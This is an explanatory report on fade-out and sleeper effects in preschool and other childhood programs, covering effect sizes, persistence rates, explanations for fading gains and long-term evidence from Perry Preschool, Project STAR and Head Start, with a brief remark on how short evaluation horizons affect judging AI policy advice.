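# Fade-out and sleeper effects in social and educational programs, and what they imply for AI advice graded on near-term indicators

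## What are fade-out and sleeper effects, and how are they measured?

Fade-out is the shrinking of a program's effect on a skill or behavior after the program ends. A sleeper effect is one that appears later, after earlier measurements found no effect or found that an initial effect had disappeared. Most research on both concerns programs for children and teenagers, such as preschool, reading help, home visits by nurses, and classroom lessons about drugs. Governments and charities fund these programs largely in the hope of improving participants' later lives, but evaluators usually measure results only around the time a program finishes. Later measurements have often produced different results. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) pooled 87 randomized trials and estimated that 46% of the initial effect remained after six to twelve months. Far fewer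 studies have followed children into adulthood, and some of those found benefits that the children's earlier test scores did not predict.

### Comparison groups and the counterfactual

Children learn over the course of a year whether they attend preschool or stay at home, so a child's growth alone doesn't show the preschool's effect. The effect is the difference between how the child did and how the same child would have done without the program. Researchers call the second outcome the counterfactual, and *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects* (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an imaginary world. Evaluators can't observe it, so they use a comparison group as a stand-in.

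The comparison group has to resemble the program group. If parents sign their children up, the more motivated parents may sign up first, and their children might have done better anyway. Random assignment removes this problem. The researcher draws lots to decide who gets the program, and with enough people the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. A later difference then comes from the program or from chance, and statistical methods can estimate how large a difference chance could plausibly produce.

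When a program has more applicants than places and admits by lottery, it creates the same conditions without a researcher's help, and evaluators can compare the winners with the losers. *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) cites lottery studies of Boston's public preschools and of charter middle schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. These comparisons cover only families who applied. Some winners also turn the place down, so comparing all winners with all losers measures the effect of being offered a place rather than of attending.

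The measured effect also depends on what the comparison group gets instead of the program. Children who lose a preschool lottery may go to another preschool, and a school may find extra help for pupils left out of a tutoring trial. In both cases the measured effect is smaller than it would be if those children had received nothing.

### Effect sizes

Evaluators test both groups when the program ends (the posttest) and, if they can, again months or years later (a follow-up). Because studies use different tests with different scales, researchers convert the results into a common unit:

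effect size = (program group's mean − comparison group's mean) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their mean. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of scores fall within one SD of the mean. Watts and colleagues prefer to use the comparison group's SD when it is available, because a program may change the spread of its participants' scores. If the program group averages 103 points, the comparison group averages 100 and the SD is 15, the effect size is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.20 SD.

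An effect of 0.1 SD would move a child from the middle of the comparison group to about the 54th percentile. How much schooling that represents depends on the child's age. Bailey and colleagues cite US test data in which children gain more than 1 SD a year in kindergarten but less than a third of an SD a year in middle school. An effect of 0.1 SD is therefore less than a tenth of a year's growth for a kindergartner and about a third or more for a middle schooler.

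For adult outcomes, Hart and colleagues equate 0.05 SD with about three percentage points of college enrollment, so 0.1 SD would be about six. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, has reviewed studies linking test scores to pay. It associates a full SD with around 15% higher earnings in the most comparable programs and uses 20 to 30% as its baseline. Proportionally, 0.1 SD would raise earnings by 1.5 to 3%. This assumes that a gain in skills carries through to adult pay, which fade-out puts in doubt.

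Effects of this size are easy to miss. Hart and colleagues consider a study of average size for their collection, which starts with 916 children and loses a fifth of them by the follow-up. They calculate that it would need to find an effect of about 0.21 SD to reach statistical significance, the usual bar for ruling out chance. A follow-up that finds no statistically significant effect may therefore have missed a real one of 0.1 SD.

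### Fade-out and the persistence rate

Watts and colleagues define persistence and fade-out as two sides of the same coin:

persistence rate = follow-up effect ÷ posttest effect

In one example, a program's effect on mathematics achievement is 0.30 SD when the program ends and 0.10 SD a year later. The persistence rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%, and fade-out is the remaining 67%.

Both effects must concern the same outcome. If a program teaches counting and the follow-up tests geometry, a result of zero shows that the counting gains did not spread to geometry. Researchers call this a failure of transfer, and it leaves open whether the counting gains lasted. Bailey and colleagues describe a kindergarten mathematics program that raised scores on tests of number sense. A year later, the evaluators gave a different, broader mathematics test and found no effect, which does not show whether the children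 kept their advantage in number sense.

A test with the same name can measure different skills at different ages. In first grade, reading comprehension depends heavily on decoding, the skill of turning letters into sounds. By tenth grade, it depends mostly on understanding language. If a program permanently improved decoding and nothing else, its effect on reading comprehension would shrink as children got older.

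A shrinking effect also need not mean that anyone has forgotten anything. The scores below are invented, with an SD of 20 points throughout.

| | Start | Program end | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program group (points) | 40 | 60 | 76 | 90 |
| Comparison group (points) | 40 | 54 | 74 | 89 |
| Gap (points) | 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Effect size (SD) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
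| Persistence rate | – | – | 33% | 17% |

In the year after the program, the program group gains 16 points and the comparison group gains 20, so most of the gap closes. The same thing happened in a trial of Building Blocks, a preschool mathematics curriculum, with 834 children in Buffalo and Boston. Both groups' scores rose between preschool and first grade, but the comparison group's rose faster. According to Bailey and colleagues, the effect was 0.63 SD at the end of preschool, about 40% of that by the end of first grade, and almost nothing by fourth grade.

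Some early-childhood researchers prefer to call fade-out "catch-up" and consider it good news. *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?*, published in Education Next, disagrees. The comparison group is used to estimate what would have happened without the program, so once that group has caught up, the program's children have only the skills they would have had anyway. If the program chose children who were behind their peers, both groups are probably still behind. "Catch-up" describes the scores fairly, and the children did have the use of their extra skills for a while, but the article is right about the program's lasting effect on those skills.

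### Two meanings of "sleeper effect"

The term "sleeper effect" comes from research on persuasion. During the Second World War, the US Army showed soldiers propaganda films, and the psychologist Carl Hovland and two colleagues surveyed soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks later. The difference between soldiers who had seen a film and soldiers who had not was larger after nine weeks (Kumkale and Albarracín 2004, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*). Persuasion normally wears off, so to explain the increase, Hovland's group proposed that viewers distrusted the source at first, then forgot the source sooner than the message. Later experiments showed that most people could still name the source, and Hovland then proposed that people remember both but stop connecting them.

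Other researchers had great trouble reproducing the result. Gillig and Greenwald, in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* (1974), ran seven replications with 656 people and never saw a delayed rise in persuasion. Under some conditions they did see agreement with trusted sources decline, which narrows the difference between trusted and distrusted sources without anyone becoming more persuaded. Psychologists later called that narrowing a "relative" sleeper effect and a rise in persuasion an "absolute" one.

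Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, eventually found conditions that produced the absolute sleeper effect. Subjects had to note the message's important arguments, then receive a warning that gave them a reason for distrust, and then immediately rate the source's trustworthiness. They proposed that the message and the warning push opinion in opposite directions with about equal force, but the warning's influence decays faster. The later pooled analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín also found a stronger effect when the warning came after the message.

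Developmental psychologists adopted the term "sleeper effect" for childhood experiences with delayed consequences. In 1962 Jerome Kagan and Howard Moss suggested that children might suppress some traits during the school years and express them again later. Others were skeptical, and in 1981 Ann and Alan Clarke asked in a paper's title whether sleeper effects in development were "fact or artifact". The strict definition, given in Lancaster University's *sleeper effect* entry, is that an experience has no immediate effect and its consequences become evident only at a much later age.

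For example, Maurer, Mondloch and Lewis (2007) report in *Sleeper effects* that a lack of early visual experience permanently impairs abilities that normally emerge long after birth. Early tests of those abilities could not have revealed the damage, because no child has them at that age.

Writers on social programs often use "sleeper effect" more loosely, for cases where a program's early effect fades but its participants still do better as adults. The usual example is Perry Preschool, a small Michigan program of the 1960s. Hart and colleagues reserve "sleeper effects" for the strict sense and call the loose one "fadeout-emergence". The persistence formula can't be used for sleeper effects in the strict sense, because it would require dividing by a posttest effect of zero.

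When "sleeper effect" is used loosely, the outcome being measured usually changes over time, from a childhood test to a diploma or a wage. Bailey and colleagues therefore use "emergence" for an effect that appears in a new domain, and "reemergence" only for one that returns in the domain where it had faded.

The change of outcome can also make a small, steady effect look as if it disappeared and then returned. Hart and colleagues imagine a program whose effect on test scores falls from 0.20 SD to a statistically insignificant 0.02 SD, and which later raises college enrollment by a significant three percentage points. Three points is only about 0.05 SD, well within the margin of error around the earlier 0.02, so the effect may have been small and steady since it first faded.

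### Possible paths over time

The table shows the main possibilities, with invented effect sizes in SD. The first two columns cover childhood skills, and the last covers adult outcomes such as education or earnings.

| Path | Program end | Two years later | Adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Growth | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Complete fade-out | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fade-out to a low, lasting level | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
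| Fade-out, then adult effects | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Strict sleeper effect | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Reversal | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

We would expect growth if early skills made later ones easier to acquire. Reversal means the program group ends up worse off than it would have been without the program. Bailey and colleagues cite a preschool evaluation in which the effect on achievement tests went from positive at the end of the program to negative by second grade.

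Real studies seldom fit only one row because they measure many outcomes. Hart and colleagues warn that the same study can fit several paths, depending on which outcomes its researchers choose to report.

### Why few studies reach adulthood

Researchers have to keep measuring outcomes to find out which path a program took. Hart and colleagues screened 7,201 abstracts for US trials of childhood programs that had measured both immediate and adult effects, and ended up with 25 studies. On average, the programs started in 1991, and the studies measured adult outcomes about 14 years after the posttest.

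Long-term effects are hard to measure because a research grant lasts a few years, while a four-year-old's earnings can't be observed for about two decades. Tracing people for that long costs money, and many move away or stop replying. This loss, called attrition, shrinks the sample and can distort the results. If worse-off members of the comparison group drop out, those who remain have better average outcomes than the full group would have had, and the program's effect can appear to fade. If worse-off members of the program group drop out instead, an effect that has faded can appear to persist.

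Using school and employment records would make follow-up much cheaper. Watts, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Shine a Light*, call follow-up data "rare and expensive to generate" and want the US government to open state education records to researchers. The government has spent about $930 million building the databases for these records, but outside researchers still lack reliable access.

Funders may also be more willing to pay for a follow-up when the first results look good. Some of those results are partly due to luck that will not recur, so the effect will seem to fade even if the true effect has not changed. Hart and colleagues tested for this bias and found that trials with adult follow-ups had not started with larger effects than other trials. Within the trials, however, the outcomes that researchers kept measuring had larger initial effects (0.20 SD) than outcomes overall (0.15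 SD). In *Aiming Further*, Watts, Bailey and Li (2019) argue that the shortage of long follow-ups encourages researchers to concentrate on short-run effects.

Anyone judged on early results faces the same difficulty, whether a teacher, a government agency or an AI system that gives policy advice. The evaluation horizon is the time after which results no longer count toward the grade. If it falls at the end of the program, six of the seven paths in the table get the same grade, including the one that leaves people worse off, and the strict sleeper effect gets no credit.

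## How much do measured gains fade, and why?

Most measured gains shrink in the first year or two after a program ends. The broadest evidence comes from Watts and colleagues, who pooled 87 trials drawn from eight earlier meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others). The meta-analyses covered preschool, help with reading, lessons in social and emotional skills, and drug prevention. Watts and colleagues reviewed 305 studies and excluded 109 that had not assigned participants at random and 89 that had not measured the same participants again at least six months later.

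They also counted an outcome only if the trial used the same test at posttest and follow-up, so that a failure to transfer to a different test wouldn't be mistaken for fade-out. That left 461 outcomes. Few trials had long follow-ups, so the table below gives the posttest effect separately for the outcomes in each row.

| Time since program end | Outcomes | Posttest effect (SD) | Follow-up effect (SD) | Follow-up ÷ posttest |
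|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–12 months | 431 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 68% |
| 1–2 years | 90 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 28% |
| 2–3 years | 33 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 31% |
| 3–4 years | 30 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 29% |
| Over 4 years | 13 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 29% |

On these averages, about two-thirds of the effect remains within the first year and a little under a third after that, with no sign of further decline. This looks like fade-out to a low, lasting level, although the later rows contain few outcomes and no average beyond two years is statistically significant. Trials with long follow-ups had also started with larger effects.

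The 46% persistence rate comes from a different calculation. Watts and colleagues asked how well the posttest effect predicts the effect six to twelve months later, and fitted a straight line:

follow-up effect = 0.06 + 0.46 × posttest effect

The 46% is the slope of that line. If one program's posttest effect is 0.10 SD larger than another's, its follow-up effect will be about 0.05 SD larger on average. The constant, 0.06, is the predicted follow-up effect when the posttest effect is zero. The line predicts that a posttest effect of 0.30 SD will shrink to 0.20 SD, or two-thirds of the original, and that one of 0.15 SD will shrink to 0.13 SD, or 86%. Small effects seem to keep a larger share of their original size because the constant makes up more of the predicted follow-up effect. Watts and colleagues think the constant may reflect benefits that the posttest missed, though it could also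 come from error or from the peculiarities of individual studies.

At one to two years the slope drops to 0.17, which is not statistically significant.

### Do some kinds of program last better?

Persistence rates varied a good deal across studies, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. If some recognizable type of program did much better than average, funders could favor it. Watts and colleagues tested twelve features, including the children's age, the program's length, whether parents took part, and whether the program added school time or replaced existing lessons.

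No type of program kept its full effect. Programs that targeted both cognitive and social-emotional skills kept the least, 15%, compared with 49% for narrower ones. Programs that started after age seven kept the most, 56%, compared with 33% for those that started earlier. With twelve tests, one or two differences of this kind can easily arise by chance. In the sparser data for one to two years, the programs for younger children did better. Program features hardly helped Watts and colleagues predict the follow-up effect once they knew the posttest effect.

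Watts and colleagues also looked for individual effects that lasted. Of 199 effects that started above 0.20 SD, 37 had not shrunk by the follow-up, and the researchers could see no pattern among them. Some of the 37 came from very small trials. In one comparison of 50 children, the effect of a computerized reading program on word recognition rose from 0.28 to 1.31 SD in nine months, probably in large part by chance.

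Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) argue in *Education Next* that effects can fade even when programs are based on careful research and delivered faithfully. They are responding to some advocates of early education who blame fade-out on poor programs.

*Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social–Emotional and Cognitive Skills* (Hart and four co-authors, 2024) used the same collection of trials and found that gains in social and emotional skills, such as self-control, faded at a similar rate to cognitive gains of similar initial size. Many researchers had expected the social and emotional gains to last. Lasting gains in these skills could explain why some programs help adults whose test-score gains disappeared in childhood.

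The raw average effect of programs that targeted social-emotional skills fell from 0.20 to 0.18 SD, while that of other programs fell from 0.43 to 0.25 SD. But the social-emotional programs started with smaller effects, and smaller effects shrink less whatever the skill. Watts and colleagues expect that social-emotional programs with larger initial effects would also have more fade-out.

### One curriculum in five cities

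Pooling preschool and drug-prevention programs could hide patterns that hold within one kind of program. *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs* (Watts, Botvin and colleagues, 2026) studied only the Building Blocks mathematics curriculum. It combined the Boston and Buffalo trial with trials in Tennessee, San Diego and New York City, covering 3,381 children in all. The original researchers had grouped similar schools into blocks before random assignment, and the new analysis treated each of 41 blocks as a small experiment.

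The average effect was 0.26 SD at the end of preschool and 0.10 SD a year later. Blocks with larger posttest effects also had larger follow-up effects. The slope relating the two was 0.40, close to the 0.46 from the 87 trials, and the constant was about zero.

Fade-out was therefore roughly proportional to the initial effect. Suppose a reading program raises scores by 0.50 SD in one town, and 0.25 SD of that gain remains a year later. In a second town, the same program initially raises scores by 0.20 SD. If fade-out always removed 0.25 SD, children in the second town would end up 0.05 SD worse off than if they had never taken part. If fade-out removes half of the initial gain, they would still be 0.10 SD ahead. The Building Blocks results fit the second forecast. Even in the few blocks where program children did worse than the comparison group at first, their disadvantage tended to shrink.

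The estimate is not very secure. A typical block had only about four schools, too few for a lottery to make the groups alike, so the analysis relied on adjusting for children's earlier scores. Leaving out one city at a time gave slopes from 0.28 to 0.54. A stricter correction for the small number of cities made the slope statistically insignificant.

### Catching up and forgetting

In most blocks of the Building Blocks study, comparison children learned mathematics at a steady pace through preschool and kindergarten. Program children learned faster in preschool and then more slowly in kindergarten. The comparison group caught up, but this doesn't explain why children with a head start learned less than the others in kindergarten.

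Gains may appear to fade because program children pass on what they know to classmates in the comparison group. Comparison children would then do better than they would have without the program, and the evaluation would miss this lasting benefit. Bailey and colleagues point to a 2015 meta-analysis by the psychologist John Protzko of programs that raised children's IQ. IQ scores are adjusted for age and usually stay fairly stable, so if knowledge were spreading, the comparison group's scores should have risen after the programs ended. Instead, the comparison group's scores did not rise and the program group's scores fell. Bailey and colleagues conclude that such spillovers are probably not a major cause of fade-out. Counting may spread between classmates more easily than what IQ tests measure, so this evidence is stronger for IQ than for school subjects.

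Ordinary teaching is a more likely reason that comparison children catch up. The effect of Building Blocks faded faster where comparison children learned more during kindergarten. For each additional SD they gained, the follow-up effect was 0.53 SD smaller than the posttest effect would predict. Part of this relationship is automatic, because any gain by the comparison children narrows the gap. The average learning of both groups is a fairer measure. Fade-out was also faster where that average was higher, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

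Forgetting contributes too. According to Watts and colleagues, an earlier analysis of some of the same Building Blocks sites found that program children forgot more than comparison children in the year after preschool. People often forget quickly after a burst of learning, and children who have learned more have more to forget. Forgetting could also explain why effects fade in studies of adults, where there is little reason to expect the comparison group to pick up the skill on its own.

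### Does later schooling waste the gain?

Repetition in kindergarten does not seem to be the main reason preschool gains fade. Lessons on counting do little for children who learned to count in preschool, and US kindergarten teachers do spend time on mathematics that many of their pupils already know. But if this repetition were the main cause of fade-out, more advanced lessons should reduce it. Jade Jenkins and colleagues found in 2018 that more advanced kindergarten content did not explain why some children's gains lasted longer than others'.

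A broader version of the idea, called the sustaining environments hypothesis, is that gains last only if good schools follow. The strongest support, according to Bailey and colleagues, is a 2019 study by Rucker Johnson and Kirabo Jackson. They found that the benefits of Head Start, the US government's preschool program for poor families, lasted longer for children who went on to better-funded schools.

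Other evidence suggests that better schooling afterward does not prevent fade-out. In an experiment by Pedro Carneiro and colleagues, schools assigned pupils to classrooms at random each year. The benefits of having an effective teacher faded just as much for pupils who had another effective teacher the next year. A meta-analysis that Bailey and colleagues contributed to found that the effects of early programs were no more likely to last when better schooling followed.

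These null results don't rule out a modest benefit. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing a program's effect in good schools with its effect in weaker ones. Detecting a difference between two effects takes far more children than detecting one effect of the same size, about four times as many in a simple, evenly split design. Watts and colleagues likewise warn in their Building Blocks study that precise comparisons across blocks require a very large number of them.

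Effective teaching after preschool could also make the measured gains fade faster, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Good teachers of young children often give the most help to those who are behind, and after a preschool trial more of those children are in the comparison group. Effective teaching would then raise everyone's scores but raise the comparison group's more, so the preschool would appear to have less lasting effect. An official who ranked school districts by how long preschool gains last could therefore reward districts with the least effective kindergartens.

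*Is Intervention Fadeout a Scaling Artefact?* (Wan, Bond and colleagues, 2021) describes a third group in the Boston and Buffalo trial, whose kindergarten and first-grade teachers also received training. These children's gains faded less than those of children who had the curriculum only in preschool. But the comparison children's teachers did not get the extra training, so this result supports extending the program for the same children rather than improving schools for everyone.

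### Classmates from the same preschool

List and Uchida (2024), in *Here Today, Gone Tomorrow?*, studied a narrower part of the later environment, the other children in the classroom. Their experiment took place in Chicago Heights, a low-income district south of Chicago. Between 2010 and 2013, researchers randomly assigned three- and four-year-olds to a full-day preschool, one of two other programs, or a comparison group that received no services. The district's nine elementary schools then randomly assigned pupils to classrooms within each grade.

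The second round was necessary because schools may otherwise group pupils by ability. Preschool children with many preschool classmates might then have been stronger pupils to begin with.

Immediately after the program, the preschool children were 0.13 SD ahead of the comparison group in cognitive skills. In grades two to five, preschool children with an above-median number of classmates from the preschool group were about 0.26 SD ahead, while those with fewer were statistically indistinguishable from the comparison group. Replacing one comparison-group classmate with one from the preschool group increased a preschool child's advantage by about 0.10 SD. Across all pupils in the district, having more classmates from the preschool group made no significant difference.

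The benefit came mainly from classmates who had been in the same preschool classroom. Adjusting for classmates' skills and for disruptions in class hardly changed the results, which suggests the benefit didn't arise mainly because preschool classmates were more skilled or better behaved. List and Uchida infer that social ties help children keep what they learned.

This may also explain why classmates seemed to preserve the gain when good teaching in general did not. Good teaching helps both groups, while these classmates helped only the preschool children.

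List and Uchida's data can't establish their claim that preschool would bring its largest benefits if every child attended. The average pupil had about 19 classmates, fewer than two of them from the preschool group, so nobody observed a class in which most children had attended. If the benefit depends on already knowing classmates, universal preschool might do little for children who move on to different schools. The elementary school results also come from only 203 preschool children and 440 comparison children who enrolled in the district.

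Caroline Botvin and colleagues found a similar pattern after a preschool mathematics program, though its schools did not assign classrooms at random. Neither study detected a benefit from kindergarten classmates. A second experiment with random classroom assignment would be well worth running, because schools can keep children together at little cost.

### Skills that everyone masters

In 2005 the psychologist Scott Paris distinguished "constrained" skills, such as knowing the alphabet, which nearly every child eventually learns, from "unconstrained" skills, such as vocabulary, which can keep growing for life. He argued that early gains in constrained skills would be temporary because other children soon master the same material. Gains in unconstrained skills should last longer.

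Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts*, tested this prediction on the cognitive outcomes from the same collection of trials. Three coders classified the tests and excluded those they could not classify or agree on. That left 127 constrained and 48 unconstrained outcomes, most of them in reading and language.

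Six to twelve months after the programs ended, the average effect had fallen from 0.44 to 0.27 SD on constrained skills and from 0.34 to 0.17 SD on unconstrained skills. The persistence rate, measured as a slope, was 23 percentage points lower for unconstrained skills, the opposite of what we would expect from Paris's argument. Most of that difference disappeared when Rosengarten and colleagues adjusted for the children's ages, so it is safest to conclude that effects on the two types of skills faded at similar rates.

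A year may be too short to fully test whether gains fade because children reach a ceiling. If they were reaching one, their scores on constrained skills should have bunched together, but the spread grew slightly. Over a longer period the ceiling explanation is hard to dispute, since no child can stay ahead in the alphabet once everyone knows it. But it does not explain the first year's fade-out, which affected both constrained and unconstrained skills.

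### Is fade-out a product of the tests?

All these explanations assume that the children's advantage really shrinks. Part of the decline could instead come from how evaluators measure it.

Differences in knowledge tend to widen as children move through school, which raises the SD of their scores and turns the same gap in points into a smaller effect size. Suppose program children lead by 5 points when the SD is 10, an effect of 0.50 SD. A year later they still lead by 5 points, but the SD has grown to 14.1, so the effect has shrunk to 0.35 SD.

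Wan and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Elizabeth Cascio and Douglas Staiger that estimated how much of the fade-out comes from the widening spread of scores. On two mathematics tests, using the later test's SD throughout reduced fade-out by about 20%, so most of it remained.

A harder problem is that a point on a test doesn't always represent the same amount of learning. Wan and colleagues imagine a child who stays two skills ahead of the others. The lead looks enormous on a kindergarten test of three skills but hardly shows on a graduation test of three hundred. Yet those two skills might decide whether the child graduates, and a scale built around the passing mark would then make the lead look large.

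Wan and colleagues rescaled the scores from the Boston and Buffalo trial in many ways, always keeping them in the same order. Fade-out remained in most cases, including when they held the spread of scores constant over time and when they chose the scale on which early scores best predicted later ones. They could eliminate or even reverse it only by magnifying differences near a typical first-grader's level and treating differences elsewhere as unimportant.

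That scale removes fade-out partly by shrinking the original preschool effect, since most preschoolers score below the range it emphasizes. Wan and colleagues think there may be no single correct scale, so they do not rule out that fade-out is a scaling artifact. Still, the scales that remove it suit only an evaluator who cares mainly about first-grade mathematics. Rescaling also showed that the lasting benefits were concentrated among high scorers, with little lasting effect among low scorers, a difference that an average effect size hides.

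Tests can also match a program's lessons too closely, and researchers call such tests over-aligned. If a reading program drills a list of words and the posttest uses the same list, the effect will be large even if the children read no better in general. It will then shrink as comparison children learn those words at school or program children forget them. Watts and colleagues used the same test at both times, so their 46% can't result from evaluators switching to a broader test later. But a narrow test could still have inflated the posttest effect, and alignment was not among the twelve features they examined.

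The Building Blocks trials show how hard it is to isolate over-alignment between test and curriculum. The posttest effect was largest in Buffalo (0.67 SD), where evaluators used a test by the curriculum's developers, and zero in New York, where they used other tests. This is consistent with over-alignment, but San Diego's evaluators also used a test by the developers and found no significant effect. The Boston and Buffalo trial gave teachers extensive coaching, which could explain its larger effects just as well.

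### Can anyone predict which gains will last?

The best-supported explanations for fade-out are that the comparison group catches up and that participants forget what they learned. The widening spread of scores also makes the decline look somewhat larger than it is. The evidence on classmates is promising but comes mainly from one experiment. Funders can't yet use these findings to reliably pick programs whose effects will last.

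In an influential 2017 paper, Drew Bailey and colleagues advised programs to target skills that teaching can change, that matter for later success, and that children would not soon learn anyway. The advice is sensible and fits the fade-out of Building Blocks, since children start learning early mathematics as soon as they reach kindergarten. But according to Watts and colleagues, researchers have struggled to identify such skills in advance. Researchers offered most explanations of why a particular effect lasted or faded only after they knew the results.

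The best available predictor of a program's later effect is its effect at posttest. Watts and colleagues suggest halving the posttest effect to forecast the effect a year later. In the Building Blocks trials, knowing how faithfully teachers delivered the curriculum added little to the forecast, presumably because better delivery had already raised posttest scores.

So if two programs teach the same skill and one has a clearly larger posttest effect, that program will probably still be ahead after a year, though by less. The forecast is much less certain for the second year, because the estimated slope of 0.17 has a margin of error from slightly below zero to about 0.4. A program's early lead may carry over at nearly the first-year rate or hardly at all.

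## Which programs showed benefits after their early gains had gone?

Five programs supply most of the evidence that a program can look like a failure in childhood and still improve adult lives. They are Perry Preschool, Tennessee's class-size experiment Project STAR, Head Start, Boston's public preschools, and Moving to Opportunity, which helped poor families leave high-poverty housing projects. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

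None of the programs described below is typical. Hart and colleagues pooled 29 childhood programs with adult follow-ups and estimated an average adult effect of about 0.04 SD, or roughly two percentage points of college enrollment. Most of the effects below are larger, which is partly why researchers still discuss these programs.

### Perry Preschool

Between 1962 and 1967, researchers in Ypsilanti, Michigan, recruited 123 Black children from poor families, all with low IQ scores. They assigned 58 children to a preschool and 65 to a comparison group that got no program. The preschool children attended for two and a half hours on weekday mornings, most of them for two years, and a teacher visited each family at home every week.

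At age five, the program children had an average IQ of about 95 and the comparison children about 84, an effect of roughly 0.7 SD on the usual IQ scale, where the SD is 15. By age eight, the averages were 88 and 87, because the program group had lost much of its gain and the comparison group had risen a little.

Perry raised children's IQ scores for only a couple of years, so an evaluator who judged it by IQ in third grade would have considered it an expensive program with no lasting benefit. But researchers followed the children to age 40, and Lawrence Schweinhart and colleagues reported the results in 2005. In the program group, 60% earned at least $20,000 a year, compared with 40% of the comparison group, and 36% had been arrested five or more times, compared with 55%.

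The program group also got further in school. The Hamilton Project, a policy group at the Brookings Institution, puts the effect on high school graduation at 20 percentage points. *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2023) calculates 16.5 points from the counts at age 40. Because Perry had so few children, the margin of error on that second figure runs from about zero to 33 points. Perry is therefore good evidence that a late benefit is possible, but it gives little indication of how large a benefit to expect. Researchers who later reanalyzed the data also had to deal with flaws in the random assignment.

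The program children still did better in the early grades on some measures other than IQ. The economist James Heckman told The American Prospect that the IQ gain had disappeared by age ten but gains in noncognitive skills, such as self-control and persistence, had lasted. Heckman and two colleagues later found that the program had substantially reduced aggressive and rule-breaking behavior.

Sources disagree about how much of Perry's academic gains lasted. Sparks (2016), in *Studies Explore Reasons for 'Fade-Out' Effect*, writes that they fell by more than half between ages five and eight. Heckman maintains that scores on achievement tests, which measure what children have learned in school, did not fade out. Either way, an evaluator with a wider set of measures would have judged the program more favorably than one who had only the IQ scores.

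### Project STAR

Perry's small sample makes its results easy to doubt. Project STAR was much larger, with about 11,600 pupils in 79 Tennessee schools. Starting in 1985, the schools randomly assigned children and teachers to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils or regular classes of 22 to 25, and the experiment ran from kindergarten through third grade.

Tennessee held its lottery to test whether small classes helped. In *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?*, Raj Chetty, John Friedman and colleagues (2011) used the same lottery to study the effects of the classroom as a whole. The lottery assigned children to classrooms at random, so the classrooms within a school should have started the year roughly alike. If one ended the year well ahead, something about it had probably helped, such as the teacher, the class size or the mix of children.

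"How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?" measured the quality of a child's classroom by the end-of-year test scores of the child's classmates. It left out the child's own score because a bright child would otherwise make the classroom look good. It then linked about 95% of the pupils to US tax records to find their earnings at ages 25 to 27.

Children in better kindergarten classrooms had higher test scores at the end of the year, but this advantage faded in later grades. A school official who checked their scores in middle school would have concluded that the benefits of one good year in kindergarten don't last, and data from thousands of randomly assigned pupils would have supported this.

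But tax records showed that pupils from better classrooms were more likely to have gone to college and that they earned more in their mid-twenties. Average earnings also varied more between classrooms in the same school than chance would produce. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues estimated that a classroom one standard deviation better in its effect on earnings raised pupils' earnings by about 10%.

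Small classes, the policy Tennessee set out to test, had weaker effects. They raised college attendance at age 20 by 1.8 percentage points and had no detectable effect on earnings by age 27. Age 27 may be too early to judge earnings, since people who go to college start their careers later.

The earnings result is hard to turn into a policy. A classroom's quality includes everything that differed between rooms, and classmates' scores may partly reflect which children happened to be there. Officials can hire better teachers, but they can't give every class a favorable mix of children. The researchers did find that children whose kindergarten teacher had more experience earned more as adults, though experienced teachers may differ from new ones in other ways.

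The kindergarten test and teachers' ratings of pupils' effort and behavior were better guides to long-term effects than the middle-school tests. Children from better kindergarten classrooms still had an advantage in those ratings in fourth and eighth grade. Gray-Lobe and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that immediate gains in test scores may predict long-term effects more reliably than scores measured later.

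### Head Start

Critics of Head Start published a verdict based on its early results, and they still use it. The US government launched the program in 1965 and now spends more than $11 billion a year on it, for over 800,000 young children. In 2002 the government began the Head Start Impact Study, which randomly assigned more than 4,000 three- and four-year-olds at over 300 centers.

*Does Head Start Do Any Lasting Good?*, by Gibbs, Ludwig and Miller, reports that Head Start had improved children's academic outcomes by 0.15 to 0.3 SD at the end of the program year. By the end of kindergarten or first grade, these effects were no longer statistically significant. A second report, in 2012, followed the children to third grade and found little or no effect on cognitive skills, social and emotional skills, health or parenting.

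According to The American Prospect, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, summarized the 2012 report as "Government Preschool Fails Completely", and the columnist Charles Krauthammer cited it when he called President Obama's preschool plan "useless". The Heritage Foundation (2026) still relies on the same two reports. Gibbs, Ludwig and Miller thought it was too early to call the program ineffective, because researchers understood so little about how early education improves later life.

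Deming (2009), in *Early Childhood Intervention and Life-Cycle Skill Development*, used a long-running national survey to compare siblings where one had attended Head Start and another had not. Siblings share parents and usually a neighborhood, so the comparison removes many of the differences between families who use Head Start and families who don't. The test-score gains faded, but the Head Start children later did 0.23 SD better than their siblings on an index of young adult outcomes that included finishing high school, being in work or education, and staying out of crime. Deming calculated that this was about 80% of the effect of model programs such as Perry.

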